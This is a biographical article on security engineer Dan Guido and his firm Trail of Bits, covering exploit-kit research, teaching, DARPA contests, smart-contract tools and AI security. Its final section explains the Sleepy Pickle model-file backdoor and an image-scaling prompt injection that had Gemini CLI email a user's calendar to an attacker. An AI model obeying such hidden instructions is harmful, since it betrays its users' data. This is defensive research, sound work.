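# Dan Guido: from incident response to chief executive of Trail of Bits

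## Education, the Federal Reserve and teaching at NYU Polytechnic, 2003 to 2012

Dan Guido is an American security engineer and the chief executive of Trail of Bits, a New York software security firm he co-founded in 2012. The firm has grown to more than 140 engineers, by AI Council's count. In 2025 it won $3 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. His old university, NYU Tandon, celebrated the prize in *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. Guido began his career investigating computer break-ins at the Federal Reserve, then worked on identifying which of each year's thousands of new software flaws criminals actually used.

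A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the program or input that uses the flaw. Many vulnerabilities are listed in public databases for years without anybody writing an exploit for them, and Guido's early research is about this gap between known vulnerabilities and exploits. Incident response is the work of detecting, containing and investigating an attack on an organisation's systems. Threat intelligence is the study of what attackers actually do, to help choose defences. Offensive security means finding and exploiting flaws as an attacker would, to fix them or teach others to do so.

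### Polytechnic and the scholarship

Guido grew up on Long Island and entered Polytechnic University in Brooklyn in 2003. New York University was taking over the school while he studied there, so it appears in his biographies as Polytechnic, NYU-Poly and, today, NYU Tandon. He told Leising in *Q&A With Trail of Bits Co-Founder Dan Guido* that he introduced himself to the student security club by hacking its website and then showing up in person. He skipped the freshman requirements, started with graduate courses in computer science, and finished with freshman physics, an order he does not recommend. The degree took him about six years. NYU counts him in the class of 2008, though he remembers staying to the end of that year and perhaps a little into 2009.

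From 2005 he held a scholarship from CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, a federal programme that pays for students' security training in return for a period of government work. NYU Tandon (2021), reporting his election to the programme's hall of fame, credits the programme's internships at the National Security Agency (NSA) with helping to steer his career. Stackforce's *Dan Guido*, an aggregator's copy of his LinkedIn profile, lists two internships. In autumn 2006 he was a vulnerability analyst in Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's unit for breaking into foreign networks. In summer 2007 he held the same title in the Systems and Network Attack Center (SNAC), which despite its name belonged to the agency's defensive side and wrote guides to configuring computers safely.

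At Polytechnic, Guido worked in the student-run security lab of Nasir Memon, a computer scientist who had introduced information security courses there a few years before Guido arrived. NYU later named it the OSIRIS Lab. The university described Guido in 2021 as having helped establish the lab and in 2025 as a vital early member.

### The Federal Reserve and iSEC Partners

Guido worked at the Federal Reserve from February 2009 to June 2010, according to his LinkedIn profile. The Fed consists of a board in Washington and twelve regional banks. It moves money between commercial banks, keeps the government's accounts and knows about interest-rate decisions before they are announced, so both thieves and spies have reason to attack it. When an alarm goes off there, a responder has to confirm whether the attack is real, cut the affected machine off from the network, copy its memory and disk before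 the evidence disappears, and work out how the intruder got in and which other machines he reached before cleaning up. In *The Need for Analysis in Intelligence-Driven Defense*, the forensic analyst Harlan Carvey (2012) complained that many organisations took a suspect machine offline, wiped it and put it back to work without investigating, which destroyed whatever evidence it held about the attacker.

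A threat intelligence team keeps that information and puts it to use. According to Guido's profile, a central group gave other parts of the Federal Reserve information about attacks it had observed, tailored to each of them, and used the same evidence to plan defences for the whole organisation. This is useful for a body made of a dozen separate banks because the others can act quickly on what one bank learns from a break-in.

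His biographies differ on which job he held. Stanford Law School calls him an incident responder. A biography on an NYU page says he led the threat intelligence team, and RSA Conference's *Dan Guido* credits him with proposing and developing that function. Both descriptions fit his LinkedIn page, which says he began as an incident response analyst, handled more than a hundred incidents, and then moved to the team he had proposed, all within about seventeen months. However, these are speakers' biographies, and Stanford's cites his LinkedIn page, so they count as a single source.

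In July 2010 he became the first New York employee of iSEC Partners, a security consultancy now part of NCC Group. He tested clients' applications and read their code, led the response to an intrusion by the hacking group Gnosis at a web company he does not name, and helped write an early training course on mobile security. *hackNY Summer Series* (Kumar, 2011) records one of his talks from this period, in which he explained to student programmers how a malicious app could steal data from their own apps and judged Apple's iOS very safe. Other security people, however, paid more attention to his side project about criminals.

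### Counting what criminals use

Guido presented what he called the Exploit Intelligence Project at the SOURCE Boston conference in April 2011, and an article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, "A Case Study of Intelligence-Driven Defense", followed. He studied mass malware, malicious software that criminals spread to as many machines as they can, regardless of who owns them. Families of the time, including Zeus, SpyEye, Gozi and Clampi, stole passwords and banking details. Criminals commonly installed them with an exploit kit (also "crimeware pack"), a ready-made package on a web server. When a victim loads the page, the kit checks their browser and plug-ins and sends back a matching exploit, without the victim having to do anything else.

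Guido listed the vulnerabilities that 15 widely used kits exploited. More than 8,000 new vulnerabilities came to light in 2010. Dark Reading's *Expert: Attacks, Not Vulnerabilities, Are Keys To IT Defense* (2011) reported from the talk that the most popular kits used 13 of the past year's discoveries, and 27 from the past two years together. Dino Dai Zovi, a researcher who would later co-found Trail of Bits with Guido, told Dark Reading that companies could have given the other 99.7 percent a lower priority. His percentage seems to compare two years of exploited vulnerabilities with a single year's total. Using one year for both gives about 0.16 percent exploited, which, if anything, strengthens the finding.

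Guido explained the small number in Rapid7's *Dangerous Things #1*, an interview from early 2012, with the thesis of the whole project: "Attackers are resource-constrained too." Writing a reliable exploit is hard, and a group that wants to infect millions of machines needs a process that scales and comes to depend on it. Kit makers wrote very little themselves. They copied code from targeted attacks on companies, bug bounty programmes (in which firms pay outsiders for reports of flaws) and public disclosures of "zero-days", flaws that have no patch yet. Guido found the same pattern when he repeated the exercise two years later. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reported that he had examined 18 exploits from the top 20 packs and traced the crucial code in every one to a researcher's release, a security firm's blog post or an espionage campaign.

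If kit makers copy their exploits, a defence only has to stop the ones they can copy. Guido therefore checked which simple measures would have stopped each exploit on his list, and found that two would have stopped most of them.

The first was data execution prevention (DEP), a Windows protection. Nineteen of the flaws were memory corruption flaws, all in Internet Explorer, Firefox, Java, Flash or Adobe's PDF reader. Such a flaw lets an attacker send malformed input that overwrites part of a program's memory. The classic exploit plants the attacker's own instructions among the program's data and then makes the processor jump to them. DEP prevents the processor from running instructions in the data areas, so the program crashes and the attack fails. A skilled exploit writer can get round this by combining pieces of code that the program already contains. Few kit exploits did this, so DEP would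 have stopped 14 of the 19.

The other measure Guido suggested was turning off Java, then a common browser plug-in, for sites on the open internet. Eleven of the 15 kits attacked Java, and seven carried more than one Java exploit, according to his figures, which Kaspersky's Securelist repeated. Companies often needed Java for their internal applications, and Internet Explorer allowed administrators to leave it on for those.

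In early 2011, a hypothetical company with a few thousand Windows desktops and a small security staff would have had some 8,000 notices a year to sort through, about 22 a day, if it tried to patch everything, and no way to tell which ones mattered. Using Guido's list, it would first turn on DEP everywhere through a central setting, after checking that no old application breaks. Fourteen of the nineteen memory corruption exploits would then fail, even on unpatched machines. Next it would turn Java off for outside sites, which would block every Java exploit in the kits when it came from one of those sites. That would leave five memory corruption flaws and a few of other kinds, which the staff could patch within days while everything else waited for the ordinary schedule. "We have hard numbers now," Guido told the Boston audience. He did not tell anyone to stop patching, but argued that companies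 should consider which defenses to put in place first and be able to say what each one achieved.

### How far the method reaches

A list of the exploits in kits does not count infections, so it gives the same weight to an exploit that infected a million machines as to one that hardly ever worked. In later academic research, Dumitraș (2014) instead derived measures of security from field data to reflect what end users experienced, in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces*.

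The list also goes out of date. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* (2010) called DEP effective against the exploits then in circulation, but noted a growing body of research on bypassing it. Guido accepted that limit in the abstract of Guido (2013), *The Exploit Intelligence Project*, where he held that a few simple defences would be enough "until crimeware packs substantially advance in sophistication." But he had also found that mass malware groups copied from elite attackers, so they could get past DEP without becoming more sophisticated if a copied exploit worked unmodified. In 2012 Guido predicted that these groups could not adapt such code, and that as browsers improved they would turn to social engineering, tricking people into running the malware themselves. That may well be right, but neither DEP nor a Java setting protects a user who has agreed to install the program.

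Targeted attackers, which the industry calls APTs (advanced persistent threats), are skilled groups, often working for a state, that keep trying to break into one particular organisation. In *Re: Cyberwar talk video* (2011), a post to the Dailydave security mailing list, Guido explained that mass malware runs as one enormous campaign with nobody directing individual attacks. It therefore cannot react when a given company turns on DEP, as an interactive attacker can. He wrote that anyone who recommended EMET, Microsoft's free tool for adding such protections to older programs, as a defence against APTs "should stop".

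Rapid7's interviewer asked Guido whether the research was any use to organisations with determined adversaries. "Of course!" he replied, adding that he had used the techniques mainly against APT groups. He had chosen mass malware for the published study because it was easy to beat, the data was public, and an organisation that cannot cope with it has no hope against anything worse.

The two statements are consistent because the same method gives different results for different attackers. The method is to find out what a given group depends on and make it harder to rely on. For attackers who cannot respond, the result is DEP. For an intruder who works by hand, Guido thought defenders should target the reuse of techniques. He praised El Jefe, a monitoring tool that lets a defender who knows how the company's computers normally behave pick out activity that does not belong. An attacker facing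 it has to avoid using any trick twice, or risk exposing the whole intrusion. Guido made a similar argument about hacktivists, who break into organisations for a cause. Nobody pays them, so they are limited to the talent of their volunteers, and they favour low-effort attacks on websites, such as SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a web form.

This reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence is uneven. Guido published counts for mass malware that others could check, while for APTs readers have only his word that the approach worked. As a former Federal Reserve employee, he probably could not have offered much more.

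Guido did not claim to have invented the approach. The term "intelligence-driven defense" and much of its vocabulary came from Eric Hutchins, Mike Cloppert and Rohan Amin, whose paper he called the best single resource on the subject. They described an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of steps that an attacker must complete, so a defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. Flyingpenguin's *Exploit Intelligence* praised Guido's data but called the advice to put likely attacks first "an old song", one that the card industry had been trying to push through its security standard for years. The numbers were new, and Dark Reading's *Securing More Vulnerabilities By Patching Less* cited them in describing a company that had rebuilt its patching programme around what attackers were doing. Velazco, who was to present that work at a conference, said that compromises there fell, but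 a single firm's report on itself cannot show that the new priorities were the cause.

Consistent with this view, he advised companies in 2012 to stage a major compromise on paper, using the well-documented break-ins at Google, RSA and Sony as scripts, and see which of their defences would have mattered. He also advised them to switch on the memory protections and watch the few places in Windows that malware uses to restart itself, looking for unsigned programs, random file names, or files found on only one or two of the organisation's machines.

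### Teaching people to attack

In September 2008, before finishing his own bachelor's degree, Guido began teaching a graduate course at Polytechnic called Penetration Testing and Vulnerability Analysis, using material he wrote from scratch. Over thirteen weeks, students found their own bugs, wrote exploits for them, used the exploits to break into a target, established a foothold there and accomplished a goal. He taught code auditing, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and web hacking, and focused on bugs an attacker could use rather than on finding every flaw. Each student finished with a research project they chose themselves. Working researchers, including Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, another future co-founder of Trail of Bits, gave much of their time to the course.

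His Dailydave post defended this course. Someone had asked Dave Aitel, who owned the list, how a university could train really sharp attackers, and Aitel had answered that attackers were basically crazy people. Guido replied that he had been training them for four years and that one semester was enough. He pointed to former students at iSEC and other consultancies, and to one who had spoken at the Black Hat conference before he had. A capstone course in hacking probably attracts students who already plan to work in security, so their careers are weaker evidence for the course than he suggested. He admitted, without being asked, that the course had hardly affected the university's graduate research.

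He later taught application security alongside vulnerability analysis. From March 2012 he was also NYU-Poly's Hacker in Residence, advising student research, finding students contacts in industry and speaking to the press for the programme. Guido says he taught for seven years, which matches his listed dates of September 2008 to May 2015, a period of seven academic years in which he taught more than 300 students. NYU Tandon says he was Hacker in Residence for eight years, but by Guido's dates he held that post for less than four, until December 2015. Seven years is the better figure for his teaching, and the eight-year figure probably counts every calendar year from 2008 to 2015 in which he had some role at the school.

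Guido also competed as a student in Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), the school's student-run event, and then helped to run it. Its best-known contest is a capture the flag, in which teams solve hacking problems for points. By 2011 a student, Julian Cohen, was leading the capture the flag. More than 200 teams registered in 2010, and 85 of them scored. In 2015, 1,367 teams scored at least a point, according to Trail of Bits' *Why we give so much to CSAW* (2015). By then Guido's firm was supplying some of the problems. One gave contestants a damaged archive of source code in which three files were each wrong by a single bit, a kind of damage the company had once experienced itself. Contestants had to learn how the storage format worked, repair the files, and build the program that contained the answer.

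Guido's course materials stayed in use after he stopped teaching. NYU's OSIRIS Lab, a student lab, turned them into *Hack Night*, a thirteen-week introduction to offensive security. In May 2014, Trail of Bits released the CTF Field Guide, a free online course that combined Guido's classes with material the company had developed with DARPA for military academy students (Trail of Bits, 2014). It was meant for schools that had keen students but no one to coach them, and anyone could propose changes to it on GitHub.

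Guido founded THREADS, a research conference within CSAW that ran for three years. The first, in November 2012, dealt with mobile security (Fisher, 2012, *Dan Guido on the THREADS Mobile Security Conference*). The last, in 2014, was about automating security work. Trail of Bits' *Speaker Lineup for THREADS ’14* (2014) lists engineers from Twitter, Netflix and GitHub, and a talk on whether attackers were using automation more efficiently than defenders. The company then dropped the conference to concentrate on the competitions.

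Guido advised students who wanted a job in security to learn to code, build big projects, and write at least some of them in C, the language where memory corruption flaws are most common. He also encouraged them to play capture the flag, show people at local meetings what they could do, and ignore whatever the industry found fashionable on social media. He told Rapid7 that code repositories, research projects and contest standings "are the certifications you want to have."

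## Founding and building Trail of Bits, 2012 to 2022

Guido founded Trail of Bits in 2012 with Alexander Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi, who had both helped to teach his course at Polytechnic. Guido brought his research on mass malware, but his co-founders were better known. Dark Reading's *Security Startups Focusing On Threats, Not Malware* reported that June that Dai Zovi had hacked Macs and co-written a book on their security. Sotirov had found a serious flaw in how Windows handled animated cursors and developed "heap feng shui", a way of arranging a browser's memory so that a memory corruption flaw overwrites exactly what the attacker needs. In 2007 Sotirov and Dai Zovi had started the Pwnie Awards, an annual ceremony that honours good security research and mocks the year's worst failures.

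The three founders took no outside investment, so the firm had to fund itself from revenue. CEOInterviews' *Dan Guido on blockchain security* lists a podcast interview chapter about a government shutdown that cost the firm all its revenue. This was probably the October 2013 shutdown, and the loss suggests that the young company depended heavily on federal contracts.

### From a product to tools and audits

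The founders originally planned to sell a defence product. Guido told Dark Reading that data on attackers was already public, but that most companies could not use it to make decisions and Trail of Bits would give them the means to do so. In February 2012 he told Rapid7 that the company was "entirely focused on product development" and would have "not much" to show over the next few months.

Trail of Bits introduced a product called Javelin two years later. According to the company's *Introducing Javelin* (2014), it ran simulated attacks on a client's network, identified the employees attackers would most likely target with tailored phishing emails, and compared the client's weaknesses with those of its competitors. Guido said in Planet Argon's *Javelin Security launches* that "phishing works" and that companies had no way to see themselves as an attacker would. Javelin more or less automated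 the exercise he had been telling companies to do on paper.

Javelin does not appear in the timeline on Trail of Bits' website. The site also gives another reason for the founding: security firms hoarded knowledge, and the founders wanted to solve each problem once, build a tool and release it. This reason fits what the company became better than it fits what Guido told reporters in 2012.

Trail of Bits became a research and consulting firm. Part of its income came from security audits, in which outside experts review a client's code and design for a fixed fee over a fixed period. It also earned money from government research contracts, many of them from DARPA. Its engineers wrote tools for both kinds of work, and the firm gave many of them away.

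Guido summed up the reasoning to Leising: "I don't ever want to find the same bug twice." An auditor who spots a mistake by hand can write a program that finds it in seconds at the next client, and then spend the week on something harder. By Guido's account, this did not extend to finding cryptographic flaws in general. His staff tried to build a tool for that in about 2021 and got a "hulking monster that solved no problems". They started again from a list of some 30 specific mistakes they had already documented in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

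Trail of Bits had 13 employees in July 2014 (Trail of Bits, 2014), 32 in October 2017 (Trail of Bits, *Our team is growing*, 2017), and 80 by about the start of 2022. Guido told Leising that hacking things for money had been "the easy part" and that running the company got harder every year. By then he called himself a "pointy haired boss", and programming had become a hobby. The best-known result of that hobby is Algo, which Trail of Bits released in December 2016. Algo sets up a private VPN server that encrypts a user's internet traffic, so the user doesn't have to trust a commercial VPN company.

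### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Static analysis, one of three ways the firm's tools search programs, examines the code without running it. It is fast and can cover every line, but it raises false alarms because a suspicious line may be harmless.

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. A crash is hard evidence of a bug, but random inputs rarely get past a narrow check. If a program continues only when a 32-bit field holds one particular number, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

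Symbolic execution works out which inputs reach which parts of a program. It treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra, collects the conditions along each path through the code, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. This makes it easy to check a single path, but every branch can double the number of paths, so large programs have too many to check.

Trail of Bits combined fuzzing and symbolic execution for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch software vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA funded seven of the more than 30 teams that entered, including Trail of Bits. In the qualifying round on 3 June 2015, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 small programs with deliberate flaws.

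Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes the company's system for the competition. A fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines shared a pool of inputs, which was kept to the smallest set of inputs that together reached the most code. Typically, the fuzzer started from recorded network traffic, a symbolic engine then calculated an input that reached new code, and the fuzzer varied that input until the program crashed. The system found bugs in 65 programs, the second-best result.

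The system patched 94 programs. It translated each one into LLVM bitcode, an intermediate language that compilers use, added a check before every memory access it could not prove safe, and translated the result back. A patched program shut down cleanly instead of making an invalid access. This closed even holes the system had not found, but it made the programs slow, and 38 of the 94 lost some or all of their functions.

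Trail of Bits missed the final because its patched programs ran too slowly. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret, so the team used its own, which showed little extra processor time and too much memory use. The team therefore reduced memory use by using more processor time. For its worst patching method, it had measured a median of 33 percent extra processor time and 69 percent extra memory. DARPA's figures on the day were 76 and 28 percent. The team's own scoring put it second with 106 points, but officially it came ninth with 21.36, and only the top seven advanced. DARPA had held two practice rounds with the real tools, but the team's patching was not ready in time for either.

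The firm wrote that the round proved "without a doubt" that a machine could do a talented auditor's work. That claim was too strong, because the test used small programs with planted flaws. Later accounts also overstated the firm's result. Its website says it qualified, and AI Council's biography of Guido calls it a finalist.

### The DAO and the turn to blockchain

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and move money. In June 2016 a thief took tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract.

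Guido had paid little attention to cryptocurrency until then and thinks he owned about one bitcoin. Amber Baldet, who worked on blockchains at JPMorgan, had been telling him for at least a year that there was paid work in it, and people from the field had started coming to his firm's security meetup in New York. He told Leising that the theft convinced him because it showed that the code had real security flaws and that they led directly to lost money.

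The thief used a type of flaw called re-entrancy. In this small example, a contract keeps deposits for many people and lets each of them withdraw:

```
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

The function looks up the caller's balance, pays it out, and only then sets the balance to zero. On Ethereum the recipient can itself be a contract, whose code runs when it receives money. Suppose the contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker. The attacker's contract calls `withdraw` and receives 10 ether. Its code immediately calls `withdraw` again. The first call has not finished, so the recorded balance is still 10, and the contract pays another 10. After ten payments the contract is empty and the attacker stops. The ten calls then finish, and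 each sets the attacker's balance to zero. To fix the flaw, the programmer moves the last line, which sets the balance to zero, above the payment.

When Trail of Bits took its first blockchain clients in 2016, nobody had built static analysers or fuzzers for Ethereum, according to Trail of Bits' *Publications*. The firm released Manticore, a symbolic execution tool, in 2017, and Slither and Echidna in 2018.

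Slither is a static analyser that lists the order in which each function reads stored values, writes them and calls other contracts. In `withdraw`, it would detect that the function reads a balance before an outside call and changes it afterwards. It would report possible re-entrancy within seconds, without needing an attacker or a test. It would also flag some contracts where the outside call can only go to trusted code, so a person still has to judge each report. Guido said Slither came about because his auditors were bored of finding the same bugs in contract after contract.

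In March 2018, Trail of Bits announced Echidna as the first fuzzer for smart contracts. The developer writes down a property that should always hold, such as that the contract never has less ether than it owes its depositors. Echidna then tries random sequences of transactions to break that property. For this flaw, the developer would also have to supply a contract that calls back when it receives money, because an ordinary account has no code to run. Once Echidna tried a deposit followed by a withdrawal, the contract would hold nothing and still owe 90 ether. Echidna would then cut the sequence down to the shortest one that breaks the property.

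Manticore would treat the amounts as unknowns. With the same callback contract in place, let the attacker's deposit be *d* and the contract's total holdings *P*. Manticore would follow the path on which the attacker calls back once, and use its solver to check whether the attacker can receive more than *d*. This is possible whenever *d* is above zero and *P* is at least 2*d*, and the solver would return an example such as *d* = 1 and *P* = 2. If the programmer had put the lines in the right order, the solver would show that no amount makes this possible on that path, which random tests cannot establish, however many are run. The drawback is computing time, since each further transaction multiplies the paths.

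The firm later let developers write a property once and check it with both Echidna and Manticore. In 2020 it also reported that Manticore could find a critical bug in the Ethereum Name Service, which links readable names to online resources. The service had already issued a warning about the bug, so finding it was an easier test than finding an unknown one.

### Why a sceptic took the work

Guido told Leising that blockchain might or might not change the world and that he was "very sober about it". His reasons for working on it were technical. Smart contract languages had brought back mistakes that designers had removed from other modern languages, so there were plenty of bugs to find. But the contracts were small enough to suit automated analysis, so a developer could make up for a dangerous language by testing far more thoroughly than anyone can test a web browser. Mistakes in contracts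 were also more serious, he said. A company can patch a faulty web application and move on, so an auditor who misses a couple of bugs there does less harm.

He was also open about his commercial motive. He wanted bugs to become so hard to find that only the best people could find them, and he wanted to employ those people. He says he turned away many companies during the boom in new crypto coins after 2016 because they wanted his name to reassure investors and had little interest in security.

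Investors may mistake a security audit for a guarantee. Harrison (2026), in *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, reported that thieves had robbed two projects audited by Trail of Bits. In 2025 the trading platform Balancer lost $129 million and Bunni, a smaller one, lost $8 million. Balancer has since decided to shut down.

Both thefts exploited rounding. A contract has to round fractions of a token up or down, and a thief who can multiply a tiny error enough times can empty a pool of money. Trail of Bits wrote in its analysis of the Balancer theft that the flaw had been in the code for years, since a time when few people expected attacks on a contract's arithmetic. Harrison does not say which contracts the firm reviewed for either client. An audit covers particular code at a particular date, so the losses alone do not show that the firm's auditors missed a flaw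 in the code they reviewed.

They do show a limit of the firm's method. Slither can recognise re-entrancy because someone has described the code pattern that causes it. A rounding error looks like ordinary arithmetic, and Echidna or Manticore will catch it only if someone has thought to write the property it breaks. Guido told Leising that his firm always found at least one severe bug in a project. That reflects well on the auditors, but it also means they had no particular reason to think they had found them all.

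### AMD Flaws and Voatz

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a six-person company in Tel Aviv, paid Trail of Bits $16,000 to check its report on flaws in AMD's processors. One analyst spent a week on it, according to the Reuters story in Computerworld's *Security firm says it has found AMD chip flaws*. Bloomberg's *How Short Sellers Built A Business On Security Bugs* (2018) explained that CTS made its money by selling such research to short sellers, traders who profit when a share price falls. Researchers customarily give a manufacturer 30 to 90 days to fix a flaw before they announce it, but CTS gave AMD less than one day. On the day of the announcement, the short seller Viceroy Research published a report declaring AMD's shares worthless. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that the affair looked more like stock manipulation than a security warning.

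Guido posted on Twitter that day that "the bugs are real", regardless of the hype, and that the exploit code worked. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018) quoted him alongside researchers who were much less impressed. Two days later, Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) explained that most of the flaws let an attacker run code on a small security processor inside AMD's chips or in a similarly protected part of the system. Malware there could survive a reinstallation of the operating system, and ordinary security products could not detect it. But the attacker first needed administrator rights on the machine, and Trail of Bits saw no immediate risk to most users. AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* reported that AMD confirmed the flaws, also stressed the need for administrator access, and promised fixes within weeks.

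Trail of Bits' technical assessment held up, and the criticism concerns the firm's part in the episode. The firm said it had charged its standard rates, taken no part in the disclosure, and advised CTS to report the flaws through a CERT, a body that coordinates such reports. Guido told SearchSecurity, in *Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions*, that he had not known CTS would publish so soon, and denied passing the report to Viceroy. He also said he held no position in AMD's stock.

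His denial mattered because a CTS spokesperson had said that only Guido had seen the report before the manufacturers did. CTS later acknowledged to Bloomberg that it had shared its research with short sellers, one of whom may have tipped off Viceroy, so the suspicion of Guido looks unfounded. It is fairer to criticise his timing, because he confirmed that the flaws were real while traders were deciding what they meant. Trail of Bits did not fully explain how little most users had to fear until two days later.

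In 2020, Trail of Bits audited Voatz, an app that let people vote by phone. The company behind the app and the charity Tusk Philanthropies had hired the firm. That February, MIT researchers had reverse-engineered the app and reported that attackers could change votes. Voatz dismissed the study, partly because the researchers had used an old version of the app and had no access to the company's servers. Trail of Bits, which could read the company's code, confirmed the MIT findings.

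The audit also found more vulnerabilities. Wikipedia's *Draft:Dan Guido*, which a reviewer declined as apparently machine-written, gives a total of 16 high-severity ones, some of which would have let an attacker alter or cancel votes. West Virginia announced that it would drop the app shortly before the audit came out, in response to the MIT study, although the draft says it did so after the audit. The audit took away Voatz's main defence, which was that reviewers had looked at the wrong software.

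### iPhones

In February 2016, a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone 5C that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted a version of the phone's software that would not erase the data after ten wrong passcodes or slow down repeated guesses. Guido published an analysis concluding that Apple could make this software. The 5C lacked the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that enforces such limits in later iPhones, so software signed by Apple could remove them. A computer could then try all ten thousand four-digit codes in well under an hour. Guido called the request "completely doable and reasonable", according to Wikipedia, but thought Apple should redesign its phones so that nobody could make such a request again. The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone.

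In July 2013 Trail of Bits released iVerify, a free tool that inspected an iPhone as it started up and looked for changes that malware would have to make. In 2019 the firm launched an app of the same name, which it had developed to protect its own employees' phones. Apple isolates each app from the rest of the system, so a security app cannot directly scan the phone for malware. The iVerify app had to infer problems from indirect signs, which Guido compared to watching the clouds through a tiny window in a locked room.

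In August 2023 iVerify became an independent company. Trail of Bits' *iVerify is now an independent company* (2023) describes its business as hunting for mercenary spyware, which private firms sell to governments to break into particular people's phones. Eleven years earlier, Guido and his co-founders had set out to build a defence product based on what attackers do, and their firm had now produced one that could operate as a separate business. Trail of Bits continued to do research and audits.

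## Moving into AI and machine learning security, 2022 to 2025

Trail of Bits does two kinds of AI work. Its staff attack AI systems to find out, for example, whether a stranger can make an assistant reveal its user's calendar. They also use AI to find and repair flaws in software that may contain no AI, such as video decoders and web servers. Michael Brown, a principal security engineer, worked on both.

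Trail of Bits announced a machine learning security practice in March 2023, in *We need a new way to measure AI security*. Heidy Khlaaf, the practice's engineering director, worked with Brown and the research engineer Kelly Kaoudis, according to the firm's slides for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The team's first paper borrowed an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers state the conditions a car is meant for, called its "operational design domain". The team wanted the same kind of statement for every AI system, because it is hard to list a system's hazards without knowing what people will use it for.

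### Model files that run code

A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, which people share as a file. Many use pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions to the file, so opening a model from a stranger can run the attacker's code. Trail of Bits staff were working on this problem before the company had a machine learning security practice. Harmon, Sultanik and colleagues gave a conference talk about it, *Exploiting Machine Learning Pickle Files* (2021).

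In *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (June 2024), Boyan Milanov, an engineer at Trail of Bits, described an attack he called Sleepy Pickle. Earlier attacks used a pickle file to take over the computer that loaded it, but Sleepy Pickle targets the model. The attacker hides a small program in a model file and gets a company to use the file. When the company loads it, the program alters the model, which then behaves normally except where the attacker wants otherwise. A model that summarises web pages might, for instance, add a link to a fraudulent site. The victims are the company's customers, and the company may have no sign of a break-in to investigate.

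The surest remedy is a file format that cannot contain code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models, developed one called safetensors. The research group EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to review it, and two consultants spent a week doing so, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). For people who still use pickle, Trail of Bits later added a scanner to Fickling, its tool for inspecting pickle files. The scanner checks each file against a list of what it may do, so it does not have to recognise each new attack.

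### Instructions hidden in an image

In August 2025 two of the firm's researchers, Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain, published a new prompt injection method. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI system reads, and the model follows them as if its user had typed them. Morozova and Hussain hid instructions in an image so that they appeared only when the system shrank the image.

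Many AI systems shrink large pictures before the model receives them. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from every block of sixteen when it cuts a picture to a quarter of its width and height. Anyone who knows which pixels it keeps can use them to spell out a message and leave the rest as an ordinary photograph, so that the model receives the message even though the user sees more or less the photograph.

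Bicubic interpolation, a common method, is harder to exploit because it blends sixteen neighbouring pixels into one. But it gives some of them much more weight than others, so an attacker can alter those pixels and calculate the result. The researchers' free tool, Anamorpher, alters them in the dark parts of a picture. When the picture is shrunk, the dark background turns red and the letters stay black, so they become legible. The researchers identified which method a product used by running test images of checkerboards, circles and stripes through it and looking for the distortions that each method leaves.

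Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates the theft of a user's Google Calendar data through Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user gave the assistant a harmless-looking picture, and text hidden in it told the model to email the data to the attacker using Zapier, a service that connects applications. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Vertex AI Studio, which showed the user the full-size picture instead of the smaller version the model received.

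Open Source For You's *Trail Of Bits Launches Anamorpher, Open Source Tool Exposing Data-Theft Prompts* traces the underlying trick to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig. The theft also depended on a setting, then Zapier's default, that let the model use its tools without the user's confirmation. Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and to show users exactly what the model will receive. It said the strongest defence was to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. Confirmation would also help when the instructions arrive in an email or on a web page.

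### The Gradio audit

Gradio is a free Hugging Face library that lets developers build a web page for using a model with a few lines of Python. Trail of Bits audited Gradio's fifth version in July 2024. Its report, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024), lists 27 issues from four weeks of effort, eight of them high-severity.

The worst flaw was in the sharing feature, which gives a developer's model a public link by opening a tunnel from a Hugging Face server to the developer's computer. A configuration mistake had exposed the controls of the server's container software to the internet, and the auditors used them to take over the server. An attacker with the same access could have routed every shared link through his own computer and recorded users' files and chats. Other flaws would have let a malicious website steal login tokens or strangers read files from a developer's computer. According to Trail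 of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), Hugging Face had dealt with all the reported issues by the time it released the new version that October.

All eight high-severity flaws were in ordinary web code and server settings. Much of AI security in 2024 was therefore the same kind of work the firm had been doing for a decade.

### Guido's evidence to the CFTC

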